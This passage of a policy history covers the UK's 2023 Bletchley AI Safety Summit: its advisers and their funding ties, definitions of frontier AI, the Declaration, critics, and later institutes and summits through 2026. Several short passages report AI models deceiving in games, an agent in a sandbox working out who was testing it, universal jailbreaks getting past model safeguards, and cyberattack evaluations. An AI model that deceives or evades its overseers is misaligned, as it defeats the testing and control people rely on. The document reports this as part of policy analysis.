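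The advisory board was more mixed than critics sometimes suggest. Only one of its first seven members, Paul Christiano, had clearly built his career inside the network. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Three others came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The remaining members were Bengio, Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who led a national body for the medical profession.

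The network was much more prominent among the technical partners. ARC's evaluation team would help assess risks before the summit, and the Center for AI Safety would help the taskforce reach other scientists. Hogarth also planned to work with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and with a RAND team that included Jeff Alstott. The remaining partners were Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways to govern technology. The nonprofit's two founders joined the taskforce on secondment to study AI's social effects.

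In September 2023, Politico traced partners' funding to effective altruist donors. It also reported that Clifford had called for people to join on secondment, and that a think tank had presented a paper at No. 10. The government denied that effective altruism drove its policy.

Asking for secondments is a sensible way to hire quickly, but it favours organisations that can spare staff. A nonprofit with a large grant, or an AI company, can lend a researcher more easily than a small campaign group. This could tilt a team towards the network even if no one chose people for their beliefs. Unless someone can show that the paper at No. 10 changed a decision, it proves only access.

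The Citizens, a nonprofit that investigates technology and democracy, reported further connections in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised ARC. David Krueger, who helped the taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The article says he received this "personally", but sums that large given to academics are more often research grants than income.

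The same investigation found that Bengio's research institute had received $10 million from Google since 2016. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a longer dossier by The Citizens, noted that DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded. On 1 August, Clifford became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, according to the UK government's record of his appointments.

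Like the fellowships in Washington, these ties were real and deserved disclosure. The department was spending £100 million and should have replied when The Citizens asked how its conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice, but it did not. The investigators suspected the advisers of serving both AI companies and a philosophical movement, but evidence for one suspicion is not automatically evidence for the other. Google's money, for example, does not easily explain why Bengio signed a letter asking Google to pause.

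### Weighing the explanations

ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explain the timing. The proposals in *Future Proof* had been available for almost two years, and Sunak had been prime minister since October 2022, but it was new in the spring of 2023 that a minister could open a website and talk to the technology. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its reply to the white paper that year, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience itself stressed how quickly things had moved, listing "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

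A clever chatbot could just as well have led ministers to worry about cheating in schools, lost jobs or false news as to call a meeting about extinction. Hinton, Bengio and the company heads directed attention to the extreme risks, and they had credentials that the network mostly lacked. Inforrm, a British blog on media law, described Sunak as "jolted" into action by claims of an existential threat, despite his pro-technology reputation.

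Sunak's ambitions explain why Britain responded with a summit. Since leaving the European Union, Britain had looked for areas where it could lead, and AI was a good candidate because DeepMind was based in London. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Matthew Gill credited Sunak with "attempting global leadership". Sunak also needed something to be remembered for, because his party was far behind in the polls. A summit and a taskforce offered visibility without a fight over legislation. But the same motives would have suited a summit on AI and medicine, so they don't explain the focus on safety.

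The companies had excellent access, but there is less evidence that they started the change. In TIME's account, Sunak brought up the risks and asked for the models. There is good evidence that the companies had bargaining power over how testing would work once Sunak had decided he wanted it. When officials later asked for the models' weights, the companies refused and the government dropped the request. Officials privately admitted that the request had been a mistake, and they thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than winning the argument.

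Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre who co-wrote *Future Proof*, thought that events had changed rather than the lobbying. His reasoning is appealing because people like him had been making the case in London for years with modest results, so their lobbying can't by itself explain the change in 2023. Lobbyists usually like to take credit for a success, which makes his account somewhat more believable, but by the autumn of 2023 critics were attacking the network's influence and he had a reason to play it down.

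A larger weakness in Belfield's explanation is that the network itself produced some of the events. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement and became a partner of the taskforce a few months later. ChatGPT's release fits his explanation, but a declaration that an advocacy group drafts and circulates for signatures is lobbying as well as news. The quieter work also changed. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed experts on safety measures for the leading AI companies in 2023 and shared the results widely with British and EU policymakers.

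The network's most important contribution may have been its vocabulary. Clifford told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that the risks people wanted to discuss before the summit closely resembled a list from an effective altruism forum post, though he did not know how far one had caused the other. When he visited the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he heard the same terms for risks such as models copying themselves and helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By then an official could have picked up the network's categories of risk from a scientist or a company without ever meeting an effective altruist. The government's denial could therefore have been sincere even if the network's influence was large.

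The most likely explanation combines these causes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI an urgent issue, and scientists' warnings made concern about its extreme risks respectable. Sunak supplied the political will. The network had spent years preparing the proposals and people he needed at short notice. It is uncertain how much each cause mattered, particularly the network, because most of the public evidence shows who met whom and very little shows what changed their minds.

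### Evidence that would separate them

Each explanation predicts something different about the government's private papers.

| If this mattered most | The papers should show |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Officials raising their own estimate of the risk soon after each release, before outsiders briefed them |
| Senior scientists | Advice to Sunak in May that relied on Hinton's or Bengio's warnings |
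| The companies | Requests from them for a safety taskforce or a summit before the meeting of 24 May |
| Sunak's wish for a global role | A search for something to lead on, with AI safety as one candidate among several |
| The network | Its briefings reaching No. 10 before the decision, with proposals that officials had not already considered |

Knowing when Sunak decided to hold a summit would be especially useful. If he had decided by 24 May, as TIME's account implies, the extinction statement was published too late to cause the decision, though an early copy could have contributed. Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but they describe each meeting's purpose in only a few words. Researchers can request more detail under the Freedom of Information Act, although departments may withhold advice on policy. Otherwise, most of the papers will not reach the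 National Archives for about 20 years, until the early 2040s.

France, Germany and Japan saw the same chatbots and the same letters in 2023, but none of them called a summit on AI safety that year, so the news alone was probably not enough. Britain also had Sunak, DeepMind and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and comparing countries can't show which of these differences mattered. The comparison with Britain's own recent past is more informative. In 2021 it already had DeepMind, the institutes and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and together they may have got one sentence into a strategy.

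## Frontier AI and the Bletchley Park summit

The term "AI safety" had no agreed meaning when Sunak announced a summit on it in June 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defined it as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether to one person or the whole world. That definition covered everything from a wrongful arrest to human extinction, which was too much for a two-day summit, so the government concentrated on "frontier AI".

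### Two definitions and three test cases

For the summit, frontier AI meant highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition depends only on capability, so a model can qualify whether or not it is dangerous.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung, instead defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and his colleagues gave four examples of such abilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed safeguards would apply before anyone knew what a model was able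 to do.

The two definitions differ on GPT-4, the best model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The government counted it as frontier AI, but Anderljung and his colleagues thought no model then in use seemed to have sufficiently dangerous abilities. They still advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Their risk scale ran from a chatbot that can answer primary-school questions about biology to an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture without help.

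A hiring algorithm that only ranks job applicants falls outside both definitions, however unfairly it ranks them, because it does a single task. If the employer uses GPT-4 to rank the same applicants, the government's definition covers the model, although the difference would probably not matter to a rejected applicant.

Narrow biological and chemical design tools are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules, and it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and his colleagues left such systems out of their definition of frontier AI. They reasoned that the harm from a tool built to find poisons is intended or at least foreseeable, so more specific laws would suit it better. The UK government disagreed and added "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities to the summit's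 scope. Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit opened, also addressed narrow tools, setting a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The definitions also differ in how they treat older models. GPT-4 no longer matches the best models, so it no longer meets the government's definition of frontier AI, although it could help a criminal as much now as it could in 2023. A definition based on danger avoids that problem, but it requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. For this reason, some of the paper's contributors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities. All of the contributors acknowledged that their wording was too imprecise for a law.

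The government said it had built on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors". The closest match is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Its definition, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, covered models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Also in July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that "frontier model" was "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation and attention.

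Strait was right about the companies' definition, which would have excluded every product they had on sale. The government's version added "match or", which brought in GPT-4 and its rivals. The models it covers still change over time, but a fixed list would have been out of date within months. By the test applied to RAND's advice, the companies and the researchers around them had some influence, because they supplied the term and most of the wording. It is less clear whether the summit's scope would have been different without them, since a government worried about the newest models would have needed some name for them.

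### From a definition to an agenda

After choosing to focus on frontier AI, the government narrowed the scope to the two categories of harm it thought most likely to arise there. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their own values and intentions. This second step excluded bias and job losses, which the focus on frontier AI alone would not have done, because the most advanced models can cause both.

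The introduction said that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation mattered too, but that existing bodies could handle them better. It mentioned the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the British white paper. The hosts had good reason not to repeat other people's work at a two-day summit, but their choice meant that the prime minister's event concentrated on harms that had mostly not happened yet.

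A week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that was broader than this agenda and covered societal harms before misuse and loss of control. *Frontier AI* explains that deleting race and sex from the training data usually fails to make a model fair, because the model can infer them from names and places. It mentions recruitment, lending and healthcare as areas where biased decisions do serious damage. It also suggests that discrimination is a kind of alignment problem, since the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend, which would put a biased hiring model in the same category as a rogue superintelligence.

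The discussion paper shows that officials knew the argument about existential risk well but hardly committed themselves to it. It describes two ways people could lose control. They might gradually hand over important decisions because AI was cheaper or more effective, until taking them back became too costly. Or AI systems might actively try to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures.

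In the paper, officials could cite only early signs of the ability. Models had kept up consistent lies in simple deception games. In one experiment, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model whose output favoured one view, and they were considerably more likely to agree with that view afterwards. No system could yet survive and copy itself online without help, and the agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops. Officials concluded that catastrophic loss of control was "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and wrote that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match general human ability within twenty years.

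The officials named a different "overarching risk", that people would stop trusting AI and so lose its benefits permanently. They would hardly have put that first if they had thought extinction likely. The outside reviewers were also a mixed group, including Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both advised the government's taskforce, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. None had to endorse the text, and the government said it was not official policy.

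Press reports in October, before the summit, described a draft communiqué that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. That phrase later attracted the most attention.

### The guest list

The government had planned for about 100 participants and had about 150. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 invited organisations from academia and civil society. The network was well represented for its size. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are all on the list, as is RAND.

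The list also included several organisations that had spent years on present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, and the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the big technology companies. Strait's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, was on the list too, but no trade union was. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies, half of them headquartered in the United States.

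Sunak's invitation to China caused an argument in his party, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it. He replied in a speech a few days before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, mentioned reports that Beijing's influence would be limited.

Both sides had a point. A Chinese laboratory can build a dangerous model whatever Western governments agree among themselves, and research published in one country spreads quickly to others. But learning to test whether a model can help with weapons also teaches what such help looks like, and Western governments had reason not to share that knowledge with a rival. The summit's structure addressed both concerns fairly neatly. China joined the broad discussions and agreed to the joint declaration, but was not among the governments behind the second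 day's testing plan.

### 1 and 2 November 2023

The first day consisted mainly of eight roundtables. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The last of these included bias, elections and global inequality, although the introduction had left such harms to be addressed elsewhere. The other four roundtables were about what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

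The chairs came from several countries and professions. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the session on jumps in capability, and Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, led the one on loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is the best record of what the participants discussed, but it summarises each session without saying who held which view, so it can't show how much they agreed.

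Participants in the session on misuse judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated criminals. Teo's group found that "current models do not present an existential risk", and was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control. It also thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and suggested that governments might consider restrictions or even a pause in some kinds of development. In March, many people had thought the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause extreme. Eight months later, the British government, as the summit's chair, published a document containing a milder version of the idea.

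Participants in the session on society, led by the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, used the same vocabulary to describe different harms. They concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants in the scientists' session wanted safer designs with off switches that nobody could remove, and thought that companies should be responsible for proving their models safe.

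Attendance was much smaller on the second day, when Sunak met what the programme called "a small group of governments, companies and experts". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met other countries' ministers separately. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Sunak's session included leaders from the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India, Brazil and the African countries that had attended the first day were not listed. Ten companies or company divisions took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's new company, xAI. The government's summary of the summit says that representatives of civil society were there too, but *Safety Testing* names none of them.

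On Thursday evening, after the summit had closed, Sunak interviewed Musk, as The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had announced. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the conversation a "representative conclusion" to the summit because both had concentrated on long-term risks and caused controversy. CSIS thought more highly of the summit itself, calling it a substantive contribution to governing AI. The interview made Sunak look less independent, because he publicly questioned Musk as an admirer might when his new institute would need to examine models from Musk's company, xAI.

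### The Bletchley Declaration

On the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint text. The countries included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the agreement only in October 2024. The UK government (2023) announced the agreement during the first day's talks, so diplomats must have settled most of the wording in advance, and the roundtables can have had little effect on it.

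*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, starts with AI's benefits for health, education, science and the climate. It then turns to risks in areas of daily life such as housing, jobs and justice. The countries recognise that fairness, accountability, "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection" need attention, and note the danger of deceptive content. They call all these issues "critically important" and urgent to address.

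Only then does the Declaration turn to frontier AI, where it identifies "particular safety risks". It adopts the summit's definition of frontier AI but describes the narrow systems covered by that definition more loosely, as "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Read literally, that phrase could cover a biased hiring algorithm, though the word "relevant" lets each government exclude one.

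The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It highlights risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

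This wording gave the network more than it had ever had from so many governments, though less than its critics had feared. Washington and Beijing had both accepted a text that included "alignment", a term MIRI and the Oxford institute had spent years promoting. The countries adopted the network's description of the problem but not its estimate of how bad things could get. A country could agree to the sentence, as to other warnings of catastrophe, without any opinion on whether machines might take power.

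The Declaration affirms the importance of privacy and calls bias critically important, but it attaches no new programme to these present concerns. Its agenda for further cooperation covers "frontier AI risk". Under that agenda, countries will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to manage them, including more openness from companies, tools for safety testing, and expertise within governments. Critics who said that the summit had pushed bias aside could therefore cite the Declaration in support.

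The Bletchley Declaration created no legal duties. The countries "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "encourage". The strongest verb is "resolve", which they apply to working together, supporting a research network and continuing to talk. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" together occur five times, most notably where the countries resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Companies have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their most powerful systems but face no penalty for neglecting it. No government promised to pass a law, spend a particular sum or stop a dangerous model from going on sale. The only date in the plan is 2024, when the countries hope to meet again.

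The agreement's wording was probably weak because the summit included China, the United States and the European Union, which were writing very different rules for AI. A binding text would have required at least one of them to change course within weeks. A smaller group might have agreed to more, but its agreement would have been weaker evidence that the concern was widely shared.

### Company promises, testing and a scientific report

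The more practical results came from outside the Declaration. On 27 October, seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies at the government's request, and officials published a guide to good practice. Donelan's roundtable said companies must develop these policies further within "months, not years", and that the policies could not replace government standards and regulation.

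The testing plan came closest to placing a new constraint on companies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and says that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The statement from the session itself is more careful. In it, companies and governments *recognise the importance* of working together on tests for national security, safety and societal risks, and governments "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The statement says that tests should take place before and after release, but it doesn't say what happens if a model fails or how much of a model the testers may see. The lack of terms on access soon mattered, when the companies refused to hand over their models' weights.

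Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution. The institute's first task was to prepare tests for the models due in 2024. The government said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control, a wider remit than the summit's two categories. The United States announced its own institute that week.

The government also commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the science of frontier AI, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. The report was a sensible response to a meeting where people disagreed about basic facts. A sceptic might have preferred a different chair, because Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, but few scientists of his standing had stayed out of the argument by then. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others separately announced an £80 million programme to support AI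 for development in Africa.

Participants left the hardest ideas for later. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments should begin testing models during training and presume them dangerous, at least above some level of capability, until their developers proved them safe. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits, where governments could return to these ideas. The UK government later told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Britain could fairly claim to have led the discussion, but it had not yet imposed requirements on anyone.

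### Who was missing, and whose existence was at stake

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI, not just tech bros*. The signatories included Amnesty International and, according to the Christian think tank Ekklesia, several international union confederations that together represent tens of millions of workers.

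In an extract that UNI Global Union published, the letter called the summit a "closed-door event" that was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the organisers' press release, added that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The letter's signatories wanted attention to the threats AI posed "in the here and now".

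The government answered that it had consulted far more people than it could seat. It held official pre-summit events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and Donelan met civil society groups. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* says these discussions helped shape the conversation. The government could also point to the guest list, which included the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute.

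This is a good reply to the claim that the summit shut out critics, but a poor one to the unions. The introduction listed mass automation as a risk, and the discussion paper had a section on jobs. Yet ministers invited about 40 companies and industry bodies and no organisation that represented employees. A union official might have had little to say about pathogens, but ministers invited Salesforce, which had little to say about them either. A place at an October event was also worth less than one at the November summit, which the prime minister attended.

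The letter was partly right about the agenda. The government chose frontier risks over present ones, and its introduction said so openly. The participants resisted this choice to some extent. The chair's summary reports that people on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms with "the same energy" and urgency as frontier risks, and that many thought both could be dealt with at the same time.

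Vice-President Kamala Harris made a related objection at the US embassy in London on 1 November, while the summit's first-day sessions were under way. She began speaking at 1.43 pm, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reports that she warned of cyberattacks on a new scale and of AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions, and said people often call these the "existential threats of AI". She then argued that other threats deserved the name too. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* reports that she also wanted governments to deal with bias, discrimination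 and disinformation.

By Bostrom's definition, this is a mistake. Losing medical care may kill the man, but the term was invented to distinguish harms like this from those humanity cannot recover from. If "existential" covers every serious harm, people who fear extinction will need another word. Schaake's roundtable stretched the term in the same way on the same day.

But Harris was talking about political priorities, which a definition can't settle. The man on the health plan exists, and an official could help him now under existing laws. She still took part in the summit. She joined Sunak's session at Bletchley the next day, and The American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023) records her praising his "great leadership" in bringing the participants together. Her government had acted on the same view that Monday, with an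 executive order that covered both workplace surveillance and models that might escape human control.

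## What the summit changed: institutions, later summits and law

A summit can put a subject on governments' agendas, help build an institution or produce a binding rule. Setting an agenda is the easiest, since officials only have to agree to talk. An institution needs money and staff, and later ministers must choose to keep it. A binding rule goes furthest, because a company that breaks it faces a penalty even if it never promised to comply. The Bletchley summit helped create an institution that has outlasted two prime ministers. Its agenda lasted less well, because later hosts preferred other subjects. Britain still had no law on frontier AI in December 2026.

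### The British institute

Ian Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The UK government called it the first state-backed organisation working on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It competed with AI companies for staff, and grew to more than 100 technical employees. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at OpenAI. By May 2026 she was also advising Keir Starmer, Sunak's Labour successor as prime minister, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Peter Haas expected an expert community's views to outlast a crisis if its members got government posts, and Leung's career is a good British example.

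The British institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This implies a British figure of about $80 million. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives no separate figure for the institute.

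AISI is most useful when it can test a model before release, but it has never had a legal right to do so. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs thought this broke the agreement reached at the summit. They overstated what the agreement required, since it had set no terms of access.

Access later improved, but not steadily. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In September 2026, the radio station Gaydio relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI before release. By October, the institute again had early access to major American models, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises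 greater safeguards*.

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials. The press release, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Politico noticed that AISI's website no longer mentioned the risk of AI creating "unequal outcomes" or gave public accountability as a reason for testing models. This was a loss for people worried about present harms, because ministers had promised at the institute's launch in 2023 that it would study bias too.

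Transformer argued that ministers mainly wanted to please the new Trump administration, but in doing so had refocused the institute on catastrophic and existential risks. Some commentators thought the government was retreating from existential risk, but the evidence mostly supports Transformer's view. Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it still took seriously the problem of keeping control of AGI-like systems. In a letter to Parliament, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The House of Lords Library notes that governments of both parties have acknowledged the risk of loss of control.

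In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the researchers' first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of their work. A system that can work out who is testing it is harder to test, though this ability falls far short of escaping human control.

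### What one evaluation gave ministers

The same month, the AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. It found that Mythos continued the improvement seen in earlier models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos did significantly better than earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps. The simulations are probably the better guide to danger, because a real intruder has to keep track of the attack while moving from one weakness to the next.

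The model did better when the testers gave it more computing power, which suggested further gains were likely. But according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the institute stressed that it had run the tests under controlled conditions and had given the model access and explicit instructions. The result therefore shows what Mythos could do when told to attack, but provides little evidence about whether it would attack unprompted or succeed against an alert defender.

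Ministers used the findings almost at once. In mid-April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent British businesses an open letter urging company boards to take charge of their cybersecurity. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) shows that the government cited AISI's analysis when it announced the letter. But The Record reported that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, thought the early claims risked overstating the immediate threat.

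Without the institute, Kendall and Jarvis would have had to choose between Anthropic's account of its own product and the opinions of outsiders, few of whom could test it. In June 2023 their department had only one frontier AI researcher, so the improvement is large. However, ministers could not order Anthropic to delay the model or change its safeguards. The letter went instead to possible victims, such as supermarkets, which ministers could ask to improve their defences.

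*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, summarises AISI's first trends report, from December 2025. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent. Safeguards had also improved, and the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The department said the report was not meant to recommend policy.

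### The American institute and the scientific report

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. That August the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. After Trump returned to office, Shearer and Davies wrote in *Code Dependency* that the institute's future was in doubt.

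In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, converted the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. The new centre would still test models for dangers to national security, by voluntary agreement with their makers, but it would also defend American companies against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. By November 2026, the Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had by then signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Proposals to go further, including the bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes, were part of Washington's wider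 fight over AI that year.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley mandated, has kept its original purpose. Britain housed its secretariat at AISI. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the first full edition a landmark that showed significant progress towards an international consensus. This description was somewhat optimistic, since the experts still disagreed widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI. But ministers used the report, and Kyle cited it when he told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves.

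### How later summits changed the subject

Each summit after Bletchley had a new title, and the titles are a fair guide to what the hosts wanted to discuss.

| Summit | Host | Main text | Who stayed out | Existential or catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration | No major AI power | Warns of "catastrophic" harm; does not mention existential risk |
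| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Seoul Declaration by leaders; separate statement by ministers | China took part but did not join the ministers' statement | Ministers describe "severe" risks, including help with weapons and models that evade human oversight |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | US and UK | Neither; a short passage on trust and safety |
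| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | No major AI power; the US, China and UK all endorsed it | Neither; a short passage on secure and trustworthy AI |
| Next summit, Geneva, planned for 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | | |

The agenda in Seoul still resembled Bletchley's. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises were firmer on paper than anything at Bletchley, although each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. California's SB 53 later made part of them law by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

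By the Paris summit, the emphasis had moved to investment and development. Vice-President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. According to the AI Now Institute, the Trump administration argued at Paris and other gatherings that global regulation was an economic attack on American companies. Other governments then had reason to fear that strict rules would drive away investment or provoke Washington, and the European Union withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI.

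France had named its meeting the "Action Summit" before Trump won the 2024 election, so he can't be the whole explanation. France wanted its own AI industry and had plenty of nuclear electricity to power it, which President Macron pitched to investors as "plug, baby, plug". Technology shares had also fallen a few weeks before the summit because of a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shearer and Davies took DeepSeek's success as a sign that Britain could follow the leaders cheaply, and other governments could conclude the same.

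India had different priorities: with hundreds of millions of poor people, it had obvious reasons to ask who would benefit from AI. Later summits included more countries and more subjects, as many critics of Bletchley had wanted, but they did not produce the binding protections that many of those critics had also wanted.

There had also been no crisis serious enough to keep Kingdon's policy window open. By early 2025 governments could point to institutes, company promises and a scientific report, and the catastrophe they had discussed in 2023 had not happened.

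Britain said it did not sign in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that it wanted to stay close to Washington. Three days after the summit ended, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits either explanation.

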